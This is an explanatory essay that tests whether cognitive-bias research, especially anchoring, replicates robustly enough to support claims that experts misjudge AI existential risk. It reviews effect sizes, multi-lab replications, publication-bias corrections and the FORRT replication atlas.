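# Which judgment-bias findings are robust enough to support claims about AI risk assessment

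## The claim that cognitive biases distort judgments of AI risk

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. "Systematic" means that the errors tend in one direction. If a thousand people guess the number of sweets in a jar and their guesses scatter on both sides of the true number, their mistakes don't show a bias.

Judgments can be tested against the facts. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, yet most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R come to mind more easily. Judgments can also be tested for consistency with each other. At the Second International Congress on Forecasting, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both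 that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures. Two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, so the error was detectable before anyone knew what would happen in 1983.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who founded this line of research, ran both studies. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described them in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* for people who estimate the odds of worldwide catastrophe. He attributes such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often give good approximate answers but fail predictably in some cases.

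Writers on AI risk have used this research to argue that experts are probably too relaxed about the danger. They reason that the people who build advanced AI, or who judge its dangers, have to rely on intuition, and that several known biases in human intuition would make the danger look smaller than it is. The danger they mean is usually existential risk, which is human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future.

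### Why AI risk invites the argument

No AI system has ever wiped out or disempowered humanity, so nobody can estimate the risk from how often it has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, because they have neither a reference class of similar past cases nor a physical model to work from. Car insurers, by contrast, can use past accidents among similar drivers as a reference class. For asteroid strikes, scientists have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical model that links an asteroid's size to how often one hits.

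*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) nonetheless uses reference classes to build starting estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across nearly all domains. Freitas Groff regards the exercise as a non-speculative case for concern. But his estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600, depending on which classes one picks and how one combines them. Choosing an estimate within that range again requires judgment.

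A forecaster's good track record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates every smaller risk. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

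Experts disagree widely about AI risk. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of that group ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI still "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

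More polling adds estimates without showing whether they are accurate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm (roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if current practices continue. The paper cautions that these figures express "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Language models agree with one another more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put one survey question to 241 models, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the models learned from much the same human writing.

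When nobody can check a figure against events, attention moves to whoever gave it. This is where bias comes in.

### A list of biases from 2018

In 2018, an AI safety researcher drafted a short and fairly complete version of the argument for a long research agenda on preventing extinction from AI. A prospective coauthor, worried that academic AI researchers would not know the cognitive science, asked him to remove it. He published it on his own some years later.

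He starts from two mistakes a development team could make. The team might release a system without realising that humanity could not stop it, or it might understand how powerful the system is but wrongly believe that it is compatible with human survival. A mature science of AI safety would have tests for both mistakes. Without such a science, developers have to interpret their results by intuition.

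The illusion of control is people's tendency to expect to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. If humanity could not stop an AI, it would by definition have lost control. On this account, people who habitually overrate their control would be slow to notice that they were about to lose it. He classes this bias under the first mistake, along with scope insensitivity (a tendency to respond in much the same way to harms of very different size), and thinks that both also contribute to the second.

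Sunk cost, or escalation of commitment, is the tendency to put more into a course of action after signs that it is failing. A team might build a very powerful system and then find it difficult to align with human interests. The worry is that the team will continue with the design because it has already put so much into it, when it should switch to a safer one. He adds that software teams seem particularly prone to this. This is the only item on his list for which he cites evidence from people whose work resembles AI development.

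Mere exposure is the tendency to like a thing more after repeated contact with it. Developers work with a system throughout its development, and he also suggests that this familiarity could incline them to believe it is safe to release.

Optimism bias, in the form he uses, is people's belief that they are less at risk than their peers of cancer, divorce, car accidents and other misfortunes. He counts the release of an AI that kills everyone among the personal dangers that people discount, because the developer would die too. Developers might think their own system is safer than other people's. Or they might accept that it could hurt some people but never imagine harm severe enough to reach themselves.

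These are conjectures about how laboratory findings would apply inside an AI company, and each relies on a step that needs separate evidence. People may like a thing without judging it safe, and those who overrate their luck in a game of chance may not overrate their ability to switch off a machine. Drivers who think they are safer than average are comparing themselves with other drivers, but human extinction would kill everyone, so it is not obvious that the same bias applies.

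Because many bias experiments had failed to reproduce, the list was meant to include only biases that had reproduced well and plainly bore on AI. Those biases may be real, but the citations can't establish that they reproduce well. The newest dates from 2007. Most are reviews or meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies (53 experiments for the illusion of control, 208 for mere exposure). None is a multi-lab replication, in which many laboratories run the same fixed procedure and report every result. Pooled results depend on which studies were published, and psychology's replication crisis in the 2010s gave researchers good reason to distrust that selection.

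### Anchoring, and a longer list

The 2018 list leaves out anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number seen beforehand. Yudkowsky had given it a prominent place ten years earlier. His chapter opens with an imaginary expert on an explosive that a strong radio signal would set off. An interviewer asks the expert for a best guess at the critical signal strength, then for limits on either side that the expert is 99% sure of. Yudkowsky argues that the expert starts from the guess, moves outward until the figures begin to sound improbable, and stops too soon, so the range is too narrow. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early landmark in estimating the odds of nuclear accidents, used the same order of questions.

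Yudkowsky applies anchoring more loosely to AI. He notes that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical case, and asks how strongly a whole film must sway people if a single number shown briefly can do it. The question is fair, but the experiments he describes tested the effect of numbers, so they don't directly show that films have a similar effect.

He makes a related point about memory. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that can come. Humanity has no extinction to remember, so it may underestimate the chance of one. Here too he is reasoning from a general pattern to a special case, and he acknowledges that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed when he wrote. He thought there should be one. He was more confident about the general findings. Writing some years before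 the replication crisis, he told sceptical readers that researchers had already tried the obvious ways of making the effects disappear and had found the effects robust.

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), cognitive scientists at Carleton University, set out to extend Yudkowsky's chapter. They collected biases that could affect how people think about unprecedented catastrophes from AI, drawing on Yudkowsky, papers on biases in change management and project management, and a website's catalogue. They then read up on each bias and dropped those with less convincing evidence or without a meaningful example from AI safety. Researchers have named more than 200 biases, so some filter is unavoidable, but Roy-Stang and Davies selected first for perceived relevance and state no threshold for how much evidence is enough. To their credit,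 they do tell the reader about some disputes, such as whether willpower really runs down with use.

The paper covers the five biases unevenly, but it discusses anchoring in full. It predicts that if a respected AI researcher said all jobs would disappear within five to seven years, other researchers would give estimates closer to that figure. It also gives the example of someone who is asked whether AGI will arrive before 2050 and says no. When then asked for a year, this person says 2081, but might have said 2200 if nobody had mentioned 2050. These years are invented for illustration. The paper recommends testing whether real AI forecasts, including those of experts, shift in this way.

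For the illusion of control, the paper also outlines an experiment. Participants would play an online game with an AI that obeys their instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, then rate how much control they had from 0 to 10. Ratings well above the true level would be evidence that the illusion occurs between people and AI systems. The paper acknowledges that participants who suspect the AI of feigning obedience might give low ratings for that reason alone. It also cites evidence that stress and competition worsen the illusion, and infers that developers racing to beat a rival may be especially prone to it.

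Roy-Stang and Davies, however, draw no general conclusion about optimism and doubt that one is possible. They found that optimism and pessimism can coexist, that individuals vary a great deal, and that many factors push people one way or the other. The 2018 list includes optimism about one's own risks as a highly robust bias that applies directly to AI developers. Roy-Stang and Davies have no section on sunk cost or mere exposure. The closest effect to mere exposure in their paper is the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer, but that concerns belief in statements, whereas mere exposure concerns liking for things.

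The two lists written with AI in mind share only two of the five biases, and they conflict on one of those. The later paper is a literature review that proposes experiments but reports no new data on whether these biases distort anyone's view of AI risk.

### Biases that point the other way

The same biases could also make people too frightened of AI, as Roy-Stang and Davies say repeatedly. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger, and constant doomsday headlines may influence readers in the same way as constant corporate reassurance. The 2018 list also allows for overestimation, which would lead humanity to forgo the benefits of a technology, but sets it aside because it did not seem to be holding back AI development. That may have been a sensible reason to write about underestimation instead, but it doesn't show which error experts are making.

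Some people argue that biases lead us to overestimate AI risk, not underestimate it. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames anchoring for its author's earlier belief in the danger. It argues that because people write probabilities as percentages with a few digits, a figure with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, so they settle on one that is far too high. The author also admits to motivated reasoning, since work that might save the universe would give a life cosmic significance, and now thinks there is a good case that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection inflates estimates of the risk, since a belief that AI can change the world is a large part of what draws people into AI research.

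Writers have used anchoring to explain both why experts' ranges are too narrow and why a believer's estimate was too high. With a couple of hundred biases to choose from, a critic can find one to fit almost any opinion. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem, warning that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble at least one known psychological error. He argued that anyone who suspects an opponent of bias should first look for factual mistakes, and that if there are none, the psychology doesn't matter.

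The claim that cognitive biases distort judgments of AI risk could still matter, but only if the psychology behind it is good. That depends on whether anchoring, sunk cost, the illusion of control, optimism bias and the mere exposure effect replicate in independent laboratories, and how large the effects are. It also depends on whether the experiments measured what the argument about AI relies on, and whether the biases appear in experts as well as students. If a bias meets these conditions, the remaining question is how far it should change anyone's estimate of AI risk.

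## How to judge whether a finding can carry a claim

The 2018 list includes only biases that its author believed had reproduced well. That was a sensible filter, but an effect can reproduce well and still be too small to matter. It can also be large but concern a judgment unlike AI risk assessment, such as guessing the height of a mountain. Five questions, asked in order, separate these cases.

1. Does the effect recur in large preregistered or multi-lab tests?
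2. How large is it after correction for publication bias?
3. Is the thing that the experimenters measured the thing that the argument claims?
4. Does the effect hold in experts with real stakes?
5. Does it predict which way the error runs?

There is little point in pursuing a bias that does not replicate or has only a small effect. A bias that replicates with a sizable effect has been shown only in the people who took part in the experiments. The other three answers are needed to connect it to someone who estimates the danger from AI.

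### What an effect size measures

Most bias experiments compare two groups. In one experiment, the psychologists Daniel Oppenheimer and Benoît Monin asked people to imagine walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. Some imagined three sixes, others two sixes and a three, and everyone then guessed how many times the man had rolled before they came in. The result of one roll gives no information about how many rolls came before it, yet those who imagined three sixes guessed higher. Psychologists call this the retrospective gambler's fallacy.

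The usual measure of such a difference is Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the dice experiment with 5,942 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found a d of 0.61, which means the two averages were about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Some papers report g, which is d adjusted slightly for small samples.

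An effect size of d can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated person. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the treated person's score minus the untreated person's also follows a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations of the original scores, this difference has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The treated person therefore scores higher with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

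With no effect, a random treated person has a 50% chance of outscoring a random member of the control group. That chance rises to about 58% at a d of 0.27, which Klein and colleagues found for sunk cost, about 67% at 0.62, and about 72% at 0.825. Many psychologists would call 0.825 a large effect, but the person from the control group would still score higher more than one time in four.

Researchers express the uncertainty in an estimate of d as a confidence interval. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Oppenheimer and Monin's original experiment gave a d of 0.69 with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.21, which is compatible with anything from a slight effect to a very large one. The replication's 99% interval ran from 0.54 to 0.68, which is less than a seventh as wide, even though a 99% interval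 is wider than a 95% interval calculated from the same data.

A large d does not necessarily mean a large error, because d is the shift in the average divided by the standard deviation. If something irrelevant raises a panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 6%, and the panel's standard deviation is one percentage point, d is 1 even though the forecast moved by only one point. On a more divided panel, with a standard deviation of ten points, a two-point shift would give a d of only 0.2.

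The size of a shift also depends on the scale used to measure it. A shift from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the risk by ten, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention may care more about the tenfold increase. So converting an effect size (d) from a general-knowledge quiz into percentage points of extinction risk requires knowing how widely the experts' estimates vary, and on which scale.

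It also helps to check what the comparison group saw. In the typical anchoring experiment, one group sees a number that is much too high and the other sees one that is much too low, so d measures the difference between two groups shifted in opposite directions. If both anchors are equally strong, each shifted people's estimates by only half that difference.

### One procedure in many laboratories

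A single study can mislead by chance, or because the researchers had many reasonable ways to analyse the data and reported the one that produced a positive result. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes a project in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 published papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 d units of the original result, although 74% reached the same broad conclusion.

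Preregistration requires researchers to publicly record their hypotheses and analysis before they collect any data, so they can't choose either to fit the results. Large samples reduce the influence of chance. Multi-lab replications are usually preregistered and have large samples.

Many Labs 1, by Klein and colleagues, was the model for later replication projects. The team chose 12 published studies, containing 13 effects, that could run in a web browser, took little time and, with one exception, compared just two conditions. The selection was not random, and the team already knew that some of the effects were reliable. Each participating group had to recruit at least 80 people, and all but one did (it recruited 79). In total, 6,344 people took part in 36 samples, 27 from laboratories and nine from the internet. Twenty-five of the 36 samples were in the United States and 11 were in other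 countries.

All participants did the same tasks on the same website, translated where necessary and mostly in random order. Klein and colleagues fixed their main analyses in advance but had to revise some after the answers came in, mainly for anchoring, where people's guesses varied widely.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently. An eleventh, in which imagining a friendly meeting with a Muslim stranger makes people more willing to have one, shrank from d = 0.86 to 0.13. The other two vanished. In the original studies, a glimpse of the American flag made Americans more conservative (d = 0.50, compared with 0.03 in the replication), and a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire made people more approving of the social system (d = 0.80, compared with −0.02).

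Klein and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations, which measure how alike results are within a grouping. The correlation was 0.75 when they grouped results by effect and 0.005 when they grouped them by sample. The size of a result therefore depended heavily on which effect a laboratory was testing and hardly at all on which laboratory it was. This makes it harder to dismiss a bias as a quirk of undergraduates at one American university. It doesn't show that the bias extends to AI researchers, because most participants were college students and most of the countries were rich and Western.

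For any one effect, the statistic I² gives the share of variation between study results that chance does not explain. In its simplest form,

I² = (Q − df) / Q

where Q adds up how far the studies' results lie from their common average, giving precise studies more weight, and df is the number of studies minus one. If only chance were at work, Q would be about equal to df and I² would be near zero. Take the finding that people agree more with a quotation when they believe George Washington said it than when they believe Osama bin Laden did. Across the 36 samples Q was 67.69 and df was 35, so this formula gives 48%. Klein and colleagues used a slightly different estimator and report 52%. They suspect that part of the explanation is simple: the effect was stronger in the American samples.

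A high I² means that the average effect may not fit any particular setting very well, but the effect can still be reliable. For example, people are far more willing to say that their country should not "allow" speeches against democracy than that it should "forbid" them. The size of this effect varied between samples, with an I² of 76%, but it appeared in 35 of the 36. I² is the share of variation between results that isn't due to chance, so it also rises as studies get bigger and chance variation shrinks.

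Most published findings have never had a test like this. SCORE, a recent and much larger programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, gives some idea of what to expect of them. Its main results came out in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough to have an excellent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. 49% of the papers replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern.

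The median correlation also fell, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that is a drop in d from about 0.52 to 0.20, which means the chance that a random treated person scores higher than a random untreated person falls from 64% to 56%.

Tyner and colleagues then applied 13 different definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous definition pools the original study with its replication, which favours the original. So "replicated" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. The 49% is a reasonable starting assumption for an ordinary published claim that nobody has retested, but a poor guide to famous effects such as anchoring, for which there is direct evidence.

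### Looking up a study in the FORRT atlas

Anyone can check for direct evidence in the free replication atlas run by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a network of researchers. On the page *Has this study been replicated?* the reader enters a study's title, author or DOI (a permanent article identifier) and gets a list of known replications. Each has an outcome label, and often the sentence from which the coders took that label.

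FORRT's record for *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, a classic 1995 paper by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, lists one replication, Many Labs 1, and labels it successful. The record counts all 36 samples as a single success and gives no effect size. The supporting quotation comes from the abstract and doesn't mention anchoring. A reader who relied on the record alone would miss that the effects were larger than in the original study.

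A replication label can also make a finding look stronger than it is. FORRT's record for *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, a 1975 study of the illusion of control, lists one successful replication and one with mixed results. The quotation supporting the "successful" label also describes the effect as "smaller than expected".

These gaps follow from how FORRT builds the database. *Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, explains that software searches for self-described replications and extracts the outcome, and two people then check each entry. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* adds that the labels follow the replicating authors' own account and are not an independent judgment of quality. A close copy of the original procedure and a loose variation on the same idea can get the same label. FORRT asks readers to treat the labels "only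 as a starting point", since a failed replication can result from chance, a small sample or a botched procedure.

The same caution applies to the totals. FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* counts 979 studies with successful replications, 770 with failed ones and 586 with mixed outcomes. Successes are about 42% of these, but researchers don't choose what to replicate at random, so this share is weak evidence about psychology in general. Another 1,975 studies in the atlas have no replication on record. One of them is *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (2025), a replication and re-evaluation of anchoring. FORRT notes on that page that the lack of a recorded replication is not evidence of failure. Missing records are common. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) report in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that the replicability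 of over 95% of psychological research is unknown.

FORRT also hosts an older list, *Replications & Reversals*, which does give effect sizes, but volunteers compiled it without consistent checking. Its entry for the flag experiment has the label "mixed" directly above an average replication effect of 0.03. The atlas is good for finding papers, but judging them still requires reading them.

### How publication bias inflates an average

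For some biases no multi-lab test exists, and the best available estimate comes from a meta-analysis. Pooling many studies is a good way to reduce chance error if the studies are a fair sample of those researchers ran. Often they aren't, because journals prefer positive results and researchers tend not to publish the others.

For example, suppose the true d is 0.2 and many teams test it, each with 30 treated people and 30 controls. In groups that small, a result is statistically significant (meaning that chance alone would produce a difference so large less than 5% of the time) only if the observed d is above about 0.52. About one team in nine will get a d that large by luck. If journals publish only those results, the average published d will be about 0.64, more than three times the true value. More studies of the same kind would make the average more precise without bringing it closer to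 0.2.

Statisticians have several ways of trying to correct for this bias. Regression corrections use the fact that it affects large studies less. With 1,000 people in each group, a d of 0.09 is significant, so almost every team in the example would publish, and the average published effect would be close to 0.2. In a biased literature, small studies therefore report bigger effects than large ones. The analyst fits a line relating each study's result to its standard error (its expected chance error), then uses the line to estimate the result at a standard error of zero. This goes wrong when small studies have bigger effects for reasons other than bias, for instance because the experimenters took more trouble with each participant.

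Selection models try to correct for the fact that some results are more likely to be published than others. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) give an example in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. If a significant positive result is five times as likely to be published as any other result, the analyst can correct for this by counting each of the other published results five times. In practice the ratio is unknown, so the model has to estimate it from the published studies, along with the average effect and how much the effects vary. The common versions need many studies and some assumptions about how the true effects are distributed.

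Z-curve estimates what percentage of a set of significant results would be significant again if researchers reran the studies. It converts each result into a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero, and examines how the scores are distributed. Scores crowded just above the significance threshold of 1.96 suggest that weak studies reached significance by luck, while scores far above it suggest strong studies. *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?* (Sotola, 2023) compares z-curve's estimates with the results of large-scale replications. Z-curve doesn't yield a corrected d, so it is more useful for judging whether effects recur than for judging how large they are.

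Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) concluded that corrections for publication bias don't fully work. They compared meta-analyses with multi-lab replications of the same 15 effects. According to Lewis and colleagues, the meta-analytic estimate was typically about three times as large as the multi-lab one. After correction by several methods, the meta-analytic estimates were still considerably higher than the multi-lab results.

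Lewis and colleagues think this conclusion is circular, because the corrections have failed only if publication bias caused the whole gap. To test that, they discarded every significant positive result and pooled the rest, so that none of the remaining studies had been selected for a significant positive result. They could do this for 13 effects, and the average estimate dropped from 0.39 to 0.17. For 8 of the 13, this worst-case estimate was still higher than the multi-lab result. If selection for publication depends only on significance, as the method assumes, then publication bias can't explain the whole gap.

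Their other possible explanation is the materials. Researchers at nearly all the sites that repeated the imagined-meeting experiment asked about Muslims, even though prejudices differed across the nine countries. In the earlier studies, researchers had each chosen a group that made sense locally. Lewis and a colleague had also seen such details matter when they replicated an experiment on how people learn categories. Their first attempt gave a d of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed a handful of minor differences in procedure, they got 0.71.

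Both sides accept that the gap exists, which is what matters for reading a meta-analysis. The two kinds of estimate have a correlation of 0.72 across the 15 effects, so a pooled average is still informative. Lewis and colleagues fitted a line on which a meta-analytic d of 0.62 corresponds to a multi-lab result of about 0.32, which would cut the 67% chance to 59%. Fifteen effects, most of them about social behaviour, are too few for a conversion formula, but a pooled average with no multi-lab test behind it should probably be discounted by a similar amount.

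### From the experiment to the claim

The dice experiment produced a significant result in 30 of 36 samples. Monin and Oppenheimer (2014), who devised it, agreed in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* that people think a man has been rolling dice for longer if he has just thrown three sixes. But they pointed out that every laboratory had used the same casino dice scenario, and none had tried three threes, a lottery or a horse race. By their count, nine of the other 12 studies in the replication project also depended on a single story or set of materials.

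Repeating one story in 36 places shows that the result generalises to other people, but not that it generalises to other stories. Monin and Oppenheimer put more trust in an experiment they had run with 16 different situations in only one laboratory. The effect was strong in some situations and absent in others, but present overall.

In their reply, *Theory Building Through Replication*, Klein and colleagues conceded that their project had tested "just a single operationalization" of each idea, meaning one concrete procedure standing in for a general claim, and so couldn't show whether other procedures would give the same result. Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack made a related complaint, that an exact copy of an old procedure may no longer have the same meaning. They objected to the reuse of a questionnaire about television that they and others had fitted to German viewing habits in 1983.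 Klein and colleagues agreed that copying a procedure can go wrong in this way, but answered that it hadn't here, because the old scale had reproduced the old effect almost exactly, with a d of 0.51 against the original 0.50.

Monin and Oppenheimer's objection applies directly to AI. The sunk cost test in Many Labs 1 was a single question about whether to attend a football game on a freezing day. Repeating it in many laboratories doesn't show that the effect holds for a company that has spent years on a dangerous design. Even a small change of task can matter. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* notes that anchoring has replicated strongly for factual questions but inconsistently when people say what they would pay for a product. Forecasting extinction differs from both tasks, so applying either result to it requires an argument that the tasks are similar or, better,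 a test.

A bias found in many kinds of student may not hold in experts. Knowledge may give an expert a reason to ignore an irrelevant number. Real stakes may make people more careful, or may give them more reason to defend their existing views. The claim is about experts' judgments in their own field, so showing that professionals have the bias on trivia questions isn't enough to support it. Experts also differ in how often they learn that they were wrong, which weather forecasters can do every day but forecasters of extinction can't do at all.

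A bias can pass all these tests without showing in which direction people generally err. Many Labs 1 included Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most people prefer the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but tend to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The effect replicated well, with a d of 0.60 and almost no variation between samples beyond chance. But it gives no reason to think that people are too cautious or too reckless in general, because their preference depends on the wording they read.

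An experiment that compares two groups can show that an irrelevant feature changed people's answers without showing which group was closer to the truth. To support the claim that experts underestimate the danger from AI, an experiment needs a correct answer to measure against, and people have to err in the direction the claim requires. If the bias can shift judgments in either direction, someone also has to find out which way it shifted the experts' judgments.

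## Anchoring

In most anchoring experiments, participants first say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than a number the experimenter supplies, and then estimate the quantity. One group gets a high number and another gets a low one. If the number made no difference, both groups would give about the same estimates.

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman turned this procedure into a way of measuring the effect. They first had a calibration group estimate each quantity with no anchor. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so both were far from the typical guess but not absurd.

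In one study, 156 psychology students at Berkeley estimated 15 quantities, including the length of the Mississippi River. The anchors for the river were 70 and 2,000 miles, according to *What have I just done?*, a later paper on anchoring and memory. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the median estimates, which were 800 miles with no anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one.

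The anchoring index divides the gap between the groups' medians by the gap between the anchors:

index = (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70) = 1,200 / 1,930 ≈ 0.62

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference to the medians and 1 if the medians ended up as far apart as the anchors. Each anchor's pull can also be measured separately, starting from the calibration group's median of 800 miles. The low anchor of 70 miles moved the median down 500 miles, which is 0.68 of the 730-mile distance to the anchor. The high anchor of 2,000 miles moved it up 700 miles, which is 0.58 of the 1,200-mile distance.

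The Mississippi is about 2,340 miles long. Students who saw no anchor guessed far too low, so the high anchor brought the typical answer closer to the truth. Anchoring is a bias here in the sense that the experimenter's number changed people's answers, but it didn't make every answer worse.

### How large the effect is

Anchoring is easy to reproduce. According to the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, an instructor needs only 20 participants for a reliable classroom demonstration. The best large-scale test is Many Labs 1. Klein and colleagues gave four of the 1995 questions to 36 samples and got more than 5,200 usable answers to each question.

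| Quantity | d | 99% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.25 | 64% |
| Population of Chicago | 1.79 | 1.71 to 1.87 | 91% |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 2.14 to 2.32 | 75% |
| Babies born per day in the United States | 2.42 | 2.33 to 2.51 | 40% |

Every sample showed a significant effect on every question. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 80% of the time for the distance to New York and about 96% of the time for the number of births. The size of the effect varied a good deal between samples, perhaps because participants in some samples knew more about Everest or Chicago.

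All four figures are well above the original study's d of 0.93, but they don't show that anchoring has grown stronger, because the original figure was calculated differently. It comes from a correlation averaged over all 15 questions, whereas Klein and colleagues compared separate, randomly assigned groups on four of them. The LessWrong post also compares the raw answers, and the gap between the groups was smaller in the replication on every question. A d can rise while the gap shrinks if people's answers are less spread out.

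Klein and colleagues also changed the procedure by replacing the comparison question with a true statement, for instance that a quantity was greater than the low anchor. People who learn that Everest is taller than 2,000 feet can rule out the lowest heights and should, if anything, guess higher than before, while people who learn that it is shorter than some enormous figure should guess lower. Participants instead guessed lower after the low number and higher after the high one. They may have assumed that nobody would mention 2,000 feet unless the answer was somewhere near it, or the number may have influenced them without any reasoning on their part.

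*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect in those comparisons was g = 0.825 (95% interval 0.765 to 0.884), and it remained large after they corrected for publication bias. Because the two groups had opposite anchors, the shift from an unanchored answer would be about 0.41 if both anchors had equally large effects. At that size, a person who has seen a high anchor gives a higher estimate than a person who has seen none about 61% of the time.

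Their abstract calls the publication bias "extensive", while an earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports that correcting for it made only a small difference. Both can be true, because publishing only significant results badly distorts the record only when the true effect is small. With 30 people in each group, a study of an effect with a true d of 0.8 reaches significance about 86% of the time, so journals that print only significant results leave out few studies.

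Multi-lab results are usually smaller than meta-analytic averages, but for anchoring they are larger. The probable reason is that Schley and Weingarten pooled very different experiments, including kinds of anchoring that barely work. Their I² was 94%, so the average is a poor guide to what the next experiment will find. They found reduced or null effects in six situations:

- the number was incidental, meaning that it was merely present and nobody had to compare it with the answer
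- the number was visibly random
- the anchor came from a different dimension, such as a length before a question about weight
- participants had an incentive to be accurate
- the experimenters used a debiasing technique
- participants knew whether the true answer lay above or below the anchor.

These comparisons are between studies, which differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested such conditions directly in a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. More extreme anchors and cognitive load (a second task that occupies the mind) strengthened anchoring. Debiasing and anchors that carried less information about the answer weakened it. People who thought they knew more about the topic were less influenced by the anchor. Contrary to the meta-analysis, incentives and knowing whether the answer was above or below the anchor made little or no difference. The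 experiment deserves more weight on those two points because it was designed to test cause and effect.

Some of this evidence conflicts with what AI risk writers may have learned about anchoring. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay for a general audience, Yudkowsky describes an experiment on the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States, in which absurd anchors such as 1215 had as much effect as plausible ones such as 1905. He adds that debiasing had generally not worked well. The newer evidence suggests that extremity does matter and that debiasing helps to some degree. He also reports that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which agrees with the preregistered experiment. So it would be rash to assume that people with something at stake are immune, although a small laboratory payment is a poor substitute for having a career or company at stake.

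### Numbers with no bearing on the question

The more surprising claims about anchoring concern numbers that people have no reason to use. Wilson, Houston and Etling asked whether writing down an address is enough to shift someone's later estimate of how many physicians there are, or whether the person must compare the two numbers.

In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that a number can shift people's estimates merely by being present. They asked people what share of a new smartphone's sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58% when the phone was called P97 and 52% when it was called P17 (d = 0.30). Many Labs 2, a successor to the first project, repeated the study with 6,826 people, who estimated the share of sales in their own region. Their averages were 49.9% for P97 and 49.0% for P17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors* gives d as 0.04, with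 an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, and classes this replication and one other as failures.

The other is *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?* by Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020). They examined the idea that diners would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. In three studies of price estimates, they found no significant effect of incidental numbers, though ordinary anchoring was robust. They concluded that anchoring requires people to think explicitly about the anchor.

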